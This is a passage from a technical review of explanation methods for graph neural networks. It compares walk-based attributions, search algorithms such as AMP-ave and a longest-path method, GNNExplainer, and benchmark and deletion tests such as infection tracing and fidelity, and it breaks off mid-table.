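In return, the B-cos scores identified the important nodes well on three datasets where those nodes are known. Groß and colleagues selected as many top-scoring nodes as there were important ones, then divided the overlap between the two sets by their union. The B-cos networks reached 0.84, 0.96 and 0.91, while the best alternative on each dataset reached 0.57, 0.83 and 0.63. The alternatives explained differently trained networks, so the gap reflects both the model and the explanation method.

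All of these scores belong to nodes and their features. Groß and colleagues leave edge contributions to future work, along with networks that use averaging or attention. With the cosine factors frozen, the output expands into walks, and their contributions could be summed for each edge as in a ReLU network. Those edge scores would be complete within each layer, but they would have the same problem with deletions as the messages (3, 0) and (0, 4).

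## Computing walk contributions: sums, searches and whether they are exact

The number of walks grows exponentially with depth, so listing them is practical only for shallow networks on small or sparse graphs. Summing the contributions of many walks takes much less computation, because one backward pass through the network gives the exact total. Finding the walk with the largest contribution is harder, and the fast algorithms for it can return the wrong walk.

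### How many walks there are

If every node has k neighbours and a self-connection, (k + 1)^L walks of L steps end at each node. With k = 4, about the average in the Cora citation graph, this gives 25 walks for two layers, 3,125 for five and nearly 10 million for ten. Graphs with a few highly connected nodes usually have more walks than their average number of neighbours suggests, because many walks pass through those nodes. In a connected graph, each extra layer eventually multiplies the number of walks by the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, self-connections included. For the line 1–2–3, this eigenvalue is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which matches the growth in walks ending at node 2 from 41 after four layers to 99 after five.

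### Adding up walks in one backward pass

The distributive law, ab + ac = a(b + c), reduces the computation needed to sum over walks. In the example with nodes a, b and v, the output was a sum over four walks, which equals the product (3p − q)(pr + qs). Two more layers add another round trip from v, which multiplies the output by (pr + qs) again and doubles the number of walks. A network with 21 layers has 2,048 walks ending at v, but the product has only 11 factors.

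Schnake and colleagues score a subgraph S by the total contribution of the walks that never leave it. Listing those walks takes time of order |S|^L, where |S| is the number of nodes in S. In their 2022 paper, Xiong and colleagues replace the list with a single backward pass. Let T^(ℓ)_{mm′} be the matrix that passes the scores of node m′ in layer ℓ + 1 back to node m in layer ℓ. Its entries are the shares from the LRP rule, which for γ = 0 give the walk contributions under the frozen activation pattern. The pass computes

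$$r_m^{(\ell)} = \sum_{m' \in S} T^{(\ell)}_{mm'}\, r_{m'}^{(\ell+1)}$$

from the last layer to the first. Each vector r_m holds the total over all continuations from m that stay inside S. At the input layer, adding up the coordinates of these vectors over all nodes in S gives the subgraph's score. The time is of order L|S|², so it grows only linearly with depth.

Xiong and colleagues derived the pass from an analogy with a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. The probability of a trajectory and the contribution of a neuron-level walk are both products of one factor per step, so standard algorithms for summing trajectory probabilities can also sum walk contributions. The sums remain correct even though contributions, unlike probabilities, can be negative.

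The method needs little special code. The program runs the network forward, treats the outputs of nodes outside S as constants during automatic differentiation, and multiplies the gradient by the input features. Walks through nodes outside S are excluded because no gradient flows through those nodes.

The table gives average times for subgraphs of five nodes, on 50 random graphs per dataset. BA-2motif consists of synthetic 25-node graphs, each containing one of two five-node patterns. MUTAG and Mutagenicity contain molecules, and Graph-SST2 contains sentences as parse trees.

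| Dataset and network | Listing the walks | One backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| BA-2motif, 3-layer GIN | 0.22 s | 0.004 s |
| BA-2motif, 5-layer GIN | 6.1 s | 0.006 s |
| BA-2motif, 7-layer GIN | 142 s | 0.010 s |
| MUTAG, 3-layer GIN | 4.2 s | 0.029 s |
| Mutagenicity, 3-layer GIN | 4.3 s | 0.027 s |
| Graph-SST2, 3-layer GCN | 316 s | 0.030 s |

On a dataset of Reddit discussions with about 430 nodes per graph, listing the walks for a five-layer network ran out of memory or exceeded the six-minute limit, while the backward pass took 0.2 seconds.

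Layerwise edge contributions take equally little computation, since they are gradients. Equal shares are harder to compute, because a pass that handles one step at a time keeps no record of which edges a walk has already used, so it cannot count the walk's distinct edges.

Subgraph sums can also be used to compute a Möbius interaction between groups of nodes. Xiong and colleagues use seven such sums, one for each non-empty combination of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, to compute the total contribution of walks that visit all three elements and no others. This takes seven passes, regardless of the number of walks.

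All these totals are exact for the frozen network. In a linear network with fixed edge weights, a subgraph's score also equals the network's output on that subgraph alone. This generally doesn't hold in a ReLU network, because the score still uses the activation pattern from the full graph.

### Counting walks that step outside

A subgraph could matter because it is enough for the prediction by itself, or because the prediction changes when it is missing. The original score addresses only the first possibility, since it ignores any walk that leaves S even once. Xiong and colleagues therefore propose a more general score,

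$$R_\alpha^{S} = \sum_{\pi \text{ visits } S} \alpha^{k(\pi)}\, c(\pi),$$

where c(π) is the contribution of walk π, k(π) is the number of its positions outside S, and α is a discount between 0 and 1. With α = 0, only walks that stay inside count.

Take S to be nodes a and v in the three-node example. The walk a → v → a → v stays inside and counts in full. The two walks that visit b once have a factor of α, and b → v → b → v has a factor of α². The score is

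$$3 + 3\alpha - \alpha - \alpha^2 = 3 + 2\alpha - \alpha^2,$$

which rises from 3 at α = 0 to 4 at α = 1. For a linear network, the two ends of the range have a direct meaning. At α = 0 the score is the output of S alone, and at α = 1 it is the drop in output when S is deleted. Two backward passes are enough to compute it. One discounts every position outside S, and the other finds the total for walks that never touch S, which must then be subtracted.

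Xiong and colleagues used the score to rank nodes. At each step, they added the node that gave the highest-scoring subgraph. Ranking 25 nodes this way takes 325 subgraph scores, which would be slow if each one required listing walks. On BA-2motif, the five top-ranked nodes matched the known pattern most often when α was near 0. This is unsurprising because the rest of each graph is random.

The paper describes two tests on MUTAG and Graph-SST2, where the correct explanation is unknown. One measured how well the top nodes restored the prediction. The other used a second ranking and measured how little the output changed as nodes were removed. In both tests, the best α was sometimes nonzero. With the best α for each method, the walk-based score beat GNNExplainer and two gradient-based methods in six of eight comparisons. But these values were chosen using the test results, and the paper leaves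 a procedure for choosing α to future work, so the advantage might be smaller for a user who has to fix α in advance.

### Searching for the largest neuron-level walk

A sum of walk contributions does not show which walks it includes. Xiong and colleagues (2023) looked for the walks with the largest contributions, so that a user could inspect a few instead of all of them.

The search is easy when each walk is a single product of non-negative numbers. For a ≥ 0, max(ab, ac) = a · max(b, c), so the maximum can move inside a product just as a sum can. Their algorithm EMP-neu (exact max-product search for neuron-level walks) applies this rule from the output backwards. For each coordinate n of each node m, it computes

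$$\mu_{mn}^{(\ell)} = \max_{m',\,n'} \big|T^{(\ell)}_{mn,\,m'n'}\big|\;\mu_{m'n'}^{(\ell+1)}$$

and records which next node and coordinate gave the maximum. At the input layer it picks the largest value and follows the records forward to recover the walk. With M nodes and at most N coordinates per node, the time is of order LM²N². This is the Viterbi algorithm, long used to find the most probable path through a Markov chain.

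The absolute values are necessary because the rule fails for negative factors. If a step has a factor of −2 and its possible continuations have values of 3 and −5, the second gives the larger product, 10. But with absolute values, the search may return a walk with a large negative contribution, so EMP-neu finds walks in decreasing order of absolute contribution until it has enough positive ones.

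To find the second walk, the algorithm divides all the other walks into L + 1 groups according to the position where they first differ from the best walk. It uses the stored values to find the best walk in each group quickly, and the best of these is the second walk. The algorithm then divides that walk's group in the same way. Finding K̃ walks adds time of order K̃L²MN. On ten MUTAG molecules, more than half of the top walks were positive for γ of at least 0.2.

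That proportion can be much lower for individual graphs. Xiong and colleagues list the top 100 walks for one graph from each class of BA-2motif. In one graph, the top 64 were all negative and the 65th was positive. Storing both the largest and the smallest continuation at every coordinate would avoid this problem, since a negative factor turns the smallest into the largest.

The rankings matched those from an exhaustive search, which took over three hours compared with 3.4 seconds for EMP-neu. In the other graph, the top 54 walks had the same contribution to seven decimal places. Choosing a single "most relevant" walk to picture for such a graph would be nearly arbitrary.

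### Why ordinary walks are harder

The contribution of an ordinary walk is the sum over all the neuron-level walks inside it. Finding the walk with the largest contribution requires summing over coordinates and then maximising over nodes, and these two operations cannot be swapped. The best continuation from a node can depend on which coordinates the earlier part of the walk filled, so a search that stores only one continuation per node may discard the one that belongs to the largest-contributing walk.

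In statistics, this is the marginal MAP problem of finding the most probable values of some variables after summing over the others. *Variational Algorithms for Marginal MAP* (2013) explains that the problem is NP-hard, so no fast general algorithm is known. This holds even when the variables form a tree, where pure sums and pure maximisations are easy. *Revisiting Algebra and Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2014) similarly concludes that applying the distributive law directly cannot give fast, exact solutions to problems that mix two such operations, even on trees.

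Gene annotation is a closer match. Biologists use hidden Markov models to label the parts of a DNA sequence, and several hidden states can share one label. The probability of a label sequence is the sum of the probabilities of all the state sequences that fit it. Lyngsø and Pedersen proved that finding the most probable label sequence is NP-hard (cited in Brejová, Brown and Vinař, 2007). If labels are nodes and states are coordinates, this is the search for the largest ordinary walk with arbitrary non-negative matrices T.

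The proof leaves open whether a fast, exact algorithm exists for real graph networks, whose nodes share weight matrices and whose activation patterns come from an actual input. Such an algorithm would have to exploit this structure, because no exact method for arbitrary matrices can be fast in general unless P = NP.

### AMP-ave and its accuracy

Xiong and colleagues instead propose an approximation called AMP-ave. It also works backwards from the output, but stores one continuation per node instead of one per coordinate. For node m, it chooses the next node by

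$$\hat m' = \arg\max_{m'} \sum_{n,\,n'} T^{(\ell)}_{mn,\,m'n'}\;\mu_{m'n'}^{(\ell+1)}$$

and then computes a vector for the chosen continuation, with one number per coordinate:

$$\mu_{mn}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{n'} T^{(\ell)}_{mn,\,\hat m'n'}\;\mu_{\hat m'n'}^{(\ell+1)}.$$

The first formula sums the coordinates of m, as if the earlier part of the walk treated them alike. This is correct if the columns of the matrix for the preceding step are all the same. The second formula keeps the coordinates separate, so errors arise and build up only if the algorithm chooses a wrong node.

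AMP-ave takes no absolute values, since the totals are usually positive or zero. On BA-2motif, however, a third of the non-zero totals were negative with the recommended setting, which lowers γ from 3 in the first layer to 0 in the last. With γ = 0 in every layer, negative totals outnumbered positive ones.

To measure AMP-ave's accuracy, Xiong and colleagues listed all the walks for ten correctly classified graphs from each of four datasets and compared the true top walks with those from AMP-ave. Agreement was generally good for γ of 0.2 or more, but low for γ = 0. With the recommended setting, the average cosine similarity between a matrix's columns and their mean was above 0.8 on all four datasets. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is empirical and gives no guarantee.

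The weak result for γ = 0 matters because this setting gives gradient-times-input walk contributions. Larger values of γ tend to make the columns more alike, which helps the search but removes detail from the scores.

One possible compromise is to group similar coordinates and search over the groups. The column assumption would then hold better, but the amount of computation would grow as the number of groups raised to the power L.

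AMP-ave has the same time complexity as EMP-neu but needs much less memory, because it can work from the activations and weights without storing every matrix T. For one layer with 1,000 nodes and 32 coordinates per node, this reduces the number of stored values from about a billion to a million. The table shows run times in seconds on a laptop processor. The infection graphs have 1,000 nodes and use a four-layer network.

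| Method | BA-2motif | Infection |
|---|---|---|
| AMP-ave, top walk | 0.003 | 0.137 |
| AMP-ave, top 25 walks | 0.123 | 1.217 |
| AMP-ave, top 1,000 walks | 2.574 | 86.006 |
| Integrated gradients for edges | 0.124 | 0.514 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.371 | 60.621 |
| Listing all walks | 15.879 | over 10¹¹ |

The last figure, more than 3,000 years, overstates the difficulty. It is roughly the time needed to process all 1,000⁴ sequences of four nodes that could precede the target, at a tenth of a second each. Most of those sequences are not walks, because the graphs have only about 4,000 directed edges. With self-connections, an average target has roughly 5⁴ = 625 walks, which would take about a minute at the same speed. AMP-ave has a much clearer advantage for deeper networks and denser graphs.

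### The longest-path algorithm

He, Rafiey and colleagues observe that AMP-ave resembles a classic algorithm for finding the longest path in a graph without loops. Since the computation graph has no loops, they use that algorithm directly. According to their Theorem 5.2, it finds the most relevant ordinary walk exactly, for any graph network without skip connections, in time of order L(|V| + |E|)γ(p̄). Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of nodes and edges, and γ(p̄) is the time for one matrix multiplication with p̄ coordinates per node.

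The algorithm stores two things for every node in every layer: the next node on its best continuation, and the gradient vector of the output along that continuation. Suppose that it has reached node u in layer ℓ − 1 and is considering a next node w with stored gradient g_w. It computes

$$\text{score} = g_w\, \frac{\partial h_w^{(\ell)}}{\partial h_u^{(\ell-1)}}\, h_u^{(\ell-1)}$$

for each possible w and keeps the continuation with the highest score. The printed pseudocode has a slip here. It starts all scores at minus infinity and replaces a score only if the new one is lower, so it would never record a path. The comparison sign is presumably reversed, and the rest of this section assumes so.

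The important factor is the last one, h_u, which is the node's full activation, including the messages from all its neighbours. The algorithm therefore picks the continuation that is best for everything that arrived at u, and later walks through u have to use it. The classic longest-path algorithm can store one continuation per node because the best continuation does not depend on how a path reached the node, but with vectors it can depend on that.

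### A worked check of the exactness claim

In this example, a three-layer ReLU network has no biases, and every edge has weight 1. In the first layer, node u receives (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3) from nodes 1, 2 and 3, so its activation is (4, 3). Node u sends this vector to nodes c and d, which send their results to the output node v. Only the first unit is on in c, and only the second is on in d. The last layer adds up the units that are on, so the output depends on u's first coordinate through c and on its second through d.

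The nodes c and d can differ in this way even though they share weights. We can give each node two more coordinates, which are zero at u. In the second layer, the first unit computes the first coordinate minus the third, and the second unit computes the second minus the fourth. If another neighbour sends (0, 0, 0, 5) to c, the input to c's second unit is 3 − 5, so that unit switches off. A message of (0, 0, 5, 0) from a different neighbour switches off d's first unit in the same way, and neither of these extra messages contributes to the output.

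| Start | Through c | Through d |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Node 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Node 3 | 0 | 3 |

The six contributions add up to the output of 7, and the largest is 3, from the walk 3 → u → d → v. At node u, the algorithm scores the continuation through c at 4 and the one through d at 3, so it keeps c. The only walk from node 3 it can then find goes through c and is worth 0. The algorithm therefore returns a walk from node 1 or 2, worth 2, instead of the largest.

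Negative contributions can also make the algorithm miss the best walk, even in a linear network with one feature per node. Suppose that u receives messages of 3 and −5, so its activation is −2, and that two continuations multiply this activation by 1 and by 2. The continuations score −2 and −4, so the algorithm keeps the first. The best walk it can then return contributes 3, but the message of 3 would contribute 6 through the second continuation.

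AMP-ave makes the same mistake in the ReLU example when γ = 0. In a ReLU network without biases, its sum over coordinates equals the score in the longest-path algorithm, and both methods keep a full vector for the chosen continuation. He, Rafiey and colleagues describe AMP-ave as averaging over coordinates at each node, but the averaging only justifies the choice of the next node. They found that their algorithm recovered more of the true infection paths than AMP-ave. Since the two rules agree in this setting, the difference probably comes from the implementation or the treatment of biases.

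The longest-path algorithm is still a useful heuristic. Because it keeps the gradient vector, the score of the walk it returns is that walk's true contribution, and so a lower bound on the largest contribution. Its running time shows that the earlier searches would be faster on sparse graphs if they considered only pairs of nodes joined by an edge. With 1,000 nodes and 4,000 edges, this would reduce a factor in their running time from a million to about 5,000. In the infection experiment, the longest-path algorithm and AMP-ave each took about 8 seconds per explanation, including computing the gradients.

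That experiment used four layers and random graphs with about four incoming edges per node, so a typical target again had only a few hundred walks. Listing every walk is feasible for graphs of this size and guarantees the right answer.

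## Experiments where the important edges are known

In a synthetic task, researchers decide in advance which edges should matter. They generate graphs by a known rule, train a network to predict the rule's result, and compare the explanation with the edges that the rule used. The main test of this kind for walks is the infection task, which researchers have already used to compare the speed of search algorithms.

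### Tracing an infection

In their 2023 paper, Xiong and colleagues simulated an epidemic in groups of 1,000 people with about 4,000 directed contacts. They infected 2% of the people at random and let the disease spread for four steps. In each step, every carrier infected each neighbour with probability 0.6, and nobody recovered. They trained a four-layer GCN on 80 such simulations to predict who would be infected at the end, and tested it on another 20.

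Chance limits how accurate any prediction can be. To estimate that limit, Xiong and colleagues used an "oracle" that has access to the rules of the simulation and reruns it 1,000 times on the same graph. The oracle predicted 83.1% of the outcomes correctly and the network 82.51%, so the network's accuracy was close to the estimated limit.

For each infected person, the correct explanation is the chain of contacts through which they caught the disease. The five walks ranked highest by AMP-ave, the approximate search for ordinary walks, included the true chain in 94.22% of cases, close to the oracle's rate. The oracle is needed here too, because several chains are often possible and the graph does not determine which one occurred. In one example, three chains could have infected the target. These were AMP-ave's top three walks, with the true chain first. The edges that integrated gradients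 ranked highest did not identify the three chains.

No other fast method scored walks, so the paper's baselines compute walk scores from edge scores. They take the 25 edges with the highest integrated gradients, form every possible walk along them, and score each walk by the sum or the product of its edge scores. Integrated gradients was a reasonable choice because it had done best on a similar infection task in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021). Both baselines did clearly worse than AMP-ave.

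But the way the baselines combine scores is flawed. Suppose the true chain has three edges, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their product is 0.504, but the product of the first two alone is 0.72, so the product rule ranks the fragment higher than the full chain. The sum rule is biased toward longer walks, because any extra edge with a positive score raises the total. As Xiong and colleagues describe the procedure, a candidate walk need not start at a carrier or end at the target. A fairer baseline would include only complete paths from a carrier to the target.

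The task also favours walks because its answer is a path. A walk search returns candidates in the required form, while edge scores first have to be converted into paths. The result is good evidence that walks can recover a route, but weaker evidence that they generally identify important edges better than edge scores do.

### Distance to the nearest infection

He, Rafiey and colleagues used a deterministic version of the task. Their graphs have 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, and each possible directed edge is present with probability 0.004. The network predicts the length of the shortest path from an infected node to the target, from 0 up to "5 or more". A four-layer ReLU network trained on four graphs made no mistakes on a fifth graph.

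Explanations were produced only for targets with a single shortest path from an infected node. This makes the important edges unambiguous, because deleting any edge on that path changes the correct distance. If a target has two separate shortest paths, deleting an edge from one of them leaves the distance unchanged. The restriction excludes these targets with redundant paths, which are among the hardest to explain.

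The longest-path algorithm recovered 99.07% of the true paths, and AMP-ave recovered 91.12%. These figures are not comparable with the earlier 94.22%, which came from a test that allowed five guesses at a partly random answer.

The comparison used plain gradients (γ = 0), the setting in which AMP-ave had already been inaccurate in earlier tests. The gap therefore shows little about how AMP-ave performs when used as its developers intended. Exact search doesn't explain the gap either, since the longest-path algorithm can also miss the largest walk. The experiment covers only one trained network and one test graph.

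Recovering the infection path does not prove that a search found the walk with the largest contribution, because some other walk may contribute more in the trained network. In that case, a perfect search would miss the infection path, and a flawed one might find it by luck. Listing every walk with its contribution would show how often this happens.

One advantage of the infection task over most synthetic tasks is that, whatever rule the network has learned, information about whether node u is infected can reach the target only along walks that start at u. If u is four steps away, the network has four layers and the shortest path is unique, that path is the only such walk. If u is nearer, there are more such walks, because a walk can stay at a node or take a detour. But the network also needs information from walks that start at healthy nodes, because to predict a distance of 3 it must rule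 out infections at distances 0, 1 and 2.

### Evidence for and against a prediction

Faber and colleagues designed the negative evidence task to test whether an explanation can show that an edge counts against the prediction. In the version that He, Rafiey and colleagues ran, each graph has 2,000 nodes, of which 10 are red, 10 are blue and the rest are grey. A one-layer linear network without biases learns to predict with perfect accuracy whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. Every walk in this network is a single edge, so walk contributions, edge gradients and occlusion agree. For a node with more red neighbours, red edges have positive scores, blue edges negative scores, and grey edges scores near zero.

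GNNExplainer's mask behaves differently. Let c_u be the contribution of the edge from neighbour u, and ω_u its mask value. The masked network assigns the predicted class the probability

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_u \omega_u\, c_u\Big),$$

where σ is an increasing function that converts a score into a probability. By Proposition 4.1 of He, Rafiey and colleagues, GNNExplainer's objective (without the penalties) is best when the mask keeps exactly the edges with positive contributions. Take a node with three red neighbours worth 1 each and one blue neighbour worth −1. On the full graph, the score is 2 and the probability of red is 0.88. Dropping the blue edge raises them to 3 and 0.95, so the best mask makes the network more confident than it was. The sizes of the contributions don't matter either. An edge worth 0.1 and an edge worth 10 both get a mask value of 1.

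The earlier result about masks comes from Proposition 4.2, which covers deeper networks. An edge's best mask value is 1 if the output keeps rising as the edge's weight goes from 0 to 1, and 0 if the output keeps falling. This follows because the probability of the predicted class rises whenever its score does.

The proposition covers changes to one edge with the others held fixed, whereas GNNExplainer adjusts all the mask values together. In the example with nodes a, b and v, if every other weight is 1, the output rises with the weight q of b → v until q = 1. If the mask value of a → v is 1/2 instead, the output is 0.75 + q − q², which rises until q = 1/2 and then falls. Mask values start at 1/2 on average, so such interactions between edges can affect the result.

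Grey edges don't change the output, so without a penalty on the size of the mask, their mask values would stay where they started. The penalty lowers every value at a constant rate α, which takes the grey edges to zero. He, Rafiey and colleagues therefore predicted a mask value of 1 for edges with a gradient above α = 0.001 and 0 for all others. Across the test nodes, this prediction had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with GNNExplainer's actual masks.

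Faber and colleagues had found that GNNExplainer fails to distinguish negative evidence from irrelevant edges. The propositions explain why, since both kinds of edge get a value of zero. They also suggest training a second mask for the opposite class, which keeps the blue edges and drops the red ones. Subtracting this mask from the original gives about 1 for red edges, −1 for blue edges and 0 for grey edges. The result had an average similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients.

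The match is this close because every red neighbour counts about equally in this task. If two edges contributed 10 and 1, a mask value of 1 for both would have a cosine similarity of only 0.77 with the contributions. Reversing the class shows whether an edge counts for or against the class, but not by how much.

With three colours, the masks again matched the positive gradients, at 0.998, but the gradients for edges to neighbours of other colours were no longer negative. A three-class network has one score per class, and the score for red can count only red neighbours. A blue neighbour then leaves the red score unchanged but makes red less likely by raising the score for blue. Whether its edge counts as negative evidence therefore depends on whether the user explains the red score or the probability of red.

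On the four-layer infection network, the similarity between GNNExplainer's mask and the positive gradients was lower, at 0.85. The signs of the gradients still account for much of this mask, but not all of it.

### Finding a planted motif

BA-2motif tests edge scores directly because the correct edges are known. Each graph contains either a circle of five nodes or a "house", a square with a triangle on top, and the network classifies the graph by which one it contains. Xiong and colleagues used a three-layer GIN that classified every test graph correctly. They counted all the edges in the motif as correct and scored each edge by the largest contribution of any walk that contains it. When they went down the resulting ranking, they reached all the motif edges sooner than with GNNExplainer, edge gradients, integrated gradients or an edge-level version of GNN-LRP.

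Scoring each edge by the largest contribution among the walks through it differs from rules that count or divide contributions. In the example with a, b and v, every edge lies on a walk that contributes 3, so all four edges score 3 and the negative walks have no effect. The rule suits motif detection because one strong walk inside the motif raises the scores of several of its edges at once, but it would be a poor way to compare how much individual edges contribute.

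The experiment also doesn't show that taking the maximum works better than adding walks up, because edge-level GNN-LRP and AMP-ave differ in more than how they combine walks. The edge-level GNN-LRP scores cover only the edges in the input layer, while AMP-ave's scores use walks through all three layers.

More basically, the network might not need the motif to classify the graphs. The house is the five-node circle with one extra edge, and the graphs have 25.48 edges on average. This is about what we would expect if the random part of each graph is a tree, which would give 25 edges with a circle and 26 with a house. Every node starts with the feature 1, so after one layer of plain sums with self-connections, its value is 1 plus its number of neighbours. These values add up to 75 for a graph with a circle and 77 for one with a house, and a network could classify the graphs from this total alone.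 Every edge would then matter equally, and an explanation that correctly showed this would fail the test.

Judging by the top neuron-level walks that Xiong and colleagues list, their network seems to respond most strongly to the motif, but almost as strongly to other parts of the graph. In the graph with a circle, the top 54 walks all stay inside the circle and contribute 0.130 each. The next 18 are in the random part and contribute 0.101 each. In the graph with a house, the top 12 walks are inside the house and contribute −0.063 each, and the next 18 are outside it and contribute −0.057 each.

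### When the network uses other edges

The central problem that Faber and colleagues raised is that a comparison with planted edges assumes the trained network uses those edges. If it doesn't, a correct explanation gets a low score. According to *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating explanations, they identified five pitfalls in the usual synthetic data, including redundant evidence, poorly trained networks and answers that a trivial method can guess. They built three new benchmarks to avoid these pitfalls: infection, negative evidence and community detection. The infection experiments therefore already address part of the criticism.

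*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) describes a node classification task where the planted answer is again a house. The whole house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square or the triangle alone. An explanation that returned only the triangle would therefore score lower for omitting edges that the network didn't need. The paper proposes using the smallest motif that gives a confident prediction as the answer instead. This ties the answer to the particular network, but it could favour methods like GNNExplainer, which optimises something close to confidence on a small subgraph.

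A high score can also be misleading. In the *GraphFramEx* experiments, personalised PageRank performed best on synthetic benchmarks. This method ranks nodes by how often a random walker starting from the target visits them. It uses only the graph, not the trained network, so it cannot explain what the network does. Gradient-based methods did better on tasks with more complex graph structure.

Tortorella (2025) similarly argues that generated datasets are too easy and make explanation methods look better than they are. Datasets with realistic graphs and known answers are so scarce that chance can strongly affect comparisons. Tortorella proposes building new benchmarks from real graph classification datasets with Weisfeiler–Leman colouring, which repeatedly relabels each node according to its neighbours' labels. Harder graphs should separate the methods more clearly, but researchers would still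 have to check that a trained network uses the intended evidence.

Researchers still rely on planted motifs. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) compares its own model with GNNExplainer and integrated gradients, treating the nodes in the motif as correct and all others as incorrect. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) evaluates methods that look for a small change to the graph that alters the prediction. In node classification, it finds only moderate overlap between these changes and the planted motifs, and suggests that the methods do not consistently focus on the motif. But if a change outside the motif alters the predicted class, the network depends on something other than the motif, and the method has correctly found it.

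### A network with known reasoning

Another solution is to build the network by hand, so that its computation is known. *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson, 2025) does this with a network that imitates label propagation, in which each node takes the majority label among its neighbours. After each layer, the network rescales every node's vector to length 1, so a narrow majority counts as much as a large one.

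Nerini and colleagues define an important subgraph as a minimal set of edges whose removal lowers the probability of the predicted class to 0.5 or less. An edge is important if it belongs to at least one such set. Suppose three neighbours vote red and one votes blue. Removing one red vote leaves red in the majority, but removing any two creates a tie. All three red edges are therefore important, even though no single deletion changes the class. For two layers, they prove that an edge is important if it lies on a path that carries the winning label from its starting node, through a neighbour with the same majority, to the target.

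The experiment tested four methods on 100 target nodes in each of three citation networks, with true labels on 80% of the nodes. The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 means every important edge ranks above every unimportant one. The second number in each cell is the result after a correction described below. Deconvolution is a variant of the gradient method.

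| Method | Cora | PubMed | OGBN-ArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 99.1 → 99.5 | 99.1 → 99.1 | 95.3 → 95.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 99.5 → 100.0 | 98.8 → 99.8 | 92.1 → 96.9 |
| Deconvolution | 91.3 → 99.7 | 95.3 → 98.7 | 65.7 → 96.2 |
| LRP | 99.4 → 100.0 | 98.9 → 100.0 | 97.5 → 99.2 |

A common error was to give a high score to an edge t → s when the next edge, from s to the target, was unimportant. The correction then lowers the score of t → s, because a message cannot matter if the rest of its route is unimportant. It relies only on the fact that messages travel along walks and uses no new information about the network. The correction helped GNNExplainer little, because GNNExplainer tended to mark every edge on the misleading route as important.

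Walk contributions with frozen factors can be wrong in the same way. Suppose the target's predicted label is red and its neighbour s receives one red vote, from t, and two blue votes. Node s sends a blue message, so s → target contributes −1. The vote from t narrows the blue majority, so t → s → target contributes +1. But deleting t → s does not change what the target receives, because the rescaling returns the message from s to length 1. The +1 therefore incorrectly predicts the effect of the deletion, even though it is a correct term in the sum.

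Nerini and colleagues also found that the scores can depend on the scale of the network's weights. Multiplying the weights by a number below 1 leaves every predicted class unchanged, but it greatly improved the corrected rankings from deconvolution and LRP on dense graphs, where many scores had been too close to zero.

Because the correct answer comes from the network itself, these errors are due to the explanation methods. They may be more or less common in trained networks, which do not have to follow such a simple rule. The correct answer still depends on how importance is defined. Nerini and colleagues require every important edge to have a larger absolute score than every unimportant one. If most of a node's neighbours are red, an edge to a blue neighbour is unimportant under their definition, because removing it only strengthens the prediction. A method that scores this edge −1 would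 be correct in the negative evidence task but would break their requirement.

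## Tests that remove edges or nodes from trained networks

On most real tasks, nobody knows which edges a network should use, so a deletion test checks the explanation against the network itself. The tester removes the highest-ranked edges or nodes, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. Researchers have used such tests to compare walks with edges and to find out whether results for linear networks also hold for trained ones. The outcome can depend on what removing an edge means, which many papers do not state.

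### Necessary edges and sufficient edges

Gui and colleagues use two common measures. Let m be the set of edges that an explanation selects from a graph G, and let f be the probability of the class that the network originally predicted. For each graph,

$$\text{Fidelity}^+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus m), \qquad \text{Fidelity}^- = f(G) - f(m),$$

and the reported values are averages over the test graphs. A high Fidelity+ means that the network needs the selected edges. A low Fidelity− means that those edges are enough without the rest. Larger explanations tend to do better on both, so researchers compare methods at the same sparsity, the share of edges left out of the explanation.

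The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose a network outputs 1 if at least one of two neighbours is infected, and both are infected. An explanation that selects only one of the two edges has a Fidelity− of 0, which is ideal, and a Fidelity+ of 0, which is no better than selecting nothing. For two edges in series, selecting only one gives the opposite result. Fidelity+ is 1, because removing the edge breaks the only route, and Fidelity− is also 1, because the edge alone carries nothing to the output.

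Both measures use the order of the scores but not their sizes, so a method that scores two edges 10 and 1 gets the same result as one that scores them 10 and 9. A good result therefore supports the method's ranking of the edges, but it doesn't show that the scores are correct shares of the output.

### Estimating the output of a subgraph

In their node-flipping test, Schnake and colleagues use an explanation to estimate the output on any subgraph S. With node or edge scores, the estimate is the sum of the scores of the nodes or edges in S. With walks, they first sum the scores of walks that have the same bag of edges, then add the totals for the bags whose edges all lie in S.

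The three-node example with a, b and v shows how the estimates differ. Each node's score is the contribution of the walks that start at that node, and the edge scores are the equal shares.

| Subgraph | Node scores | Edge scores | Walks | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and v | 6 | 3.33 | 3 | 3 |
| b and v | −2 | 0.67 | −1 | −1 |
| a, b and v | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The node, edge and walk estimates are all correct for the whole graph, but only the walk estimate is correct for its subgraphs. The node scores include walks that start at a and pass through b, and these walks no longer exist once b is removed. The edge scores give the wrong sign for the subgraph of b and v. In a trained network, the walk estimate can be wrong too. If the first two layers had ReLUs, v would pass on zero in that subgraph and the output would be 0, but the walk estimate would still be −1.

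The test has two versions. The activation task starts with an empty graph and, at each step, adds the node that gives the highest output as estimated from the explanation. The pruning task starts with the full graph and, at each step, removes the node whose removal is estimated to change the output least. The activation score is the average output over the whole sequence, and the pruning score is the average distance from the original output. Adding one node at a time can understate the value of walks, because two nodes may be useful only together. Schnake and colleagues suggest replacing some of the greedy steps with steps that use each node's individual score.

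They ran the test on synthetic graphs, a sentence sentiment classifier, SchNet and VGG-16. VGG-16 is an image classifier, which they treated as a graph network on a 14 × 14 grid. Each cell below gives the activation score (higher is better) and then the pruning score (lower is better). The node scores and walks use LRP, which for SchNet is the same as gradient times input.

| Network | Node scores | GNNExplainer | Walks | Random order |
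|---|---|---|---|---|
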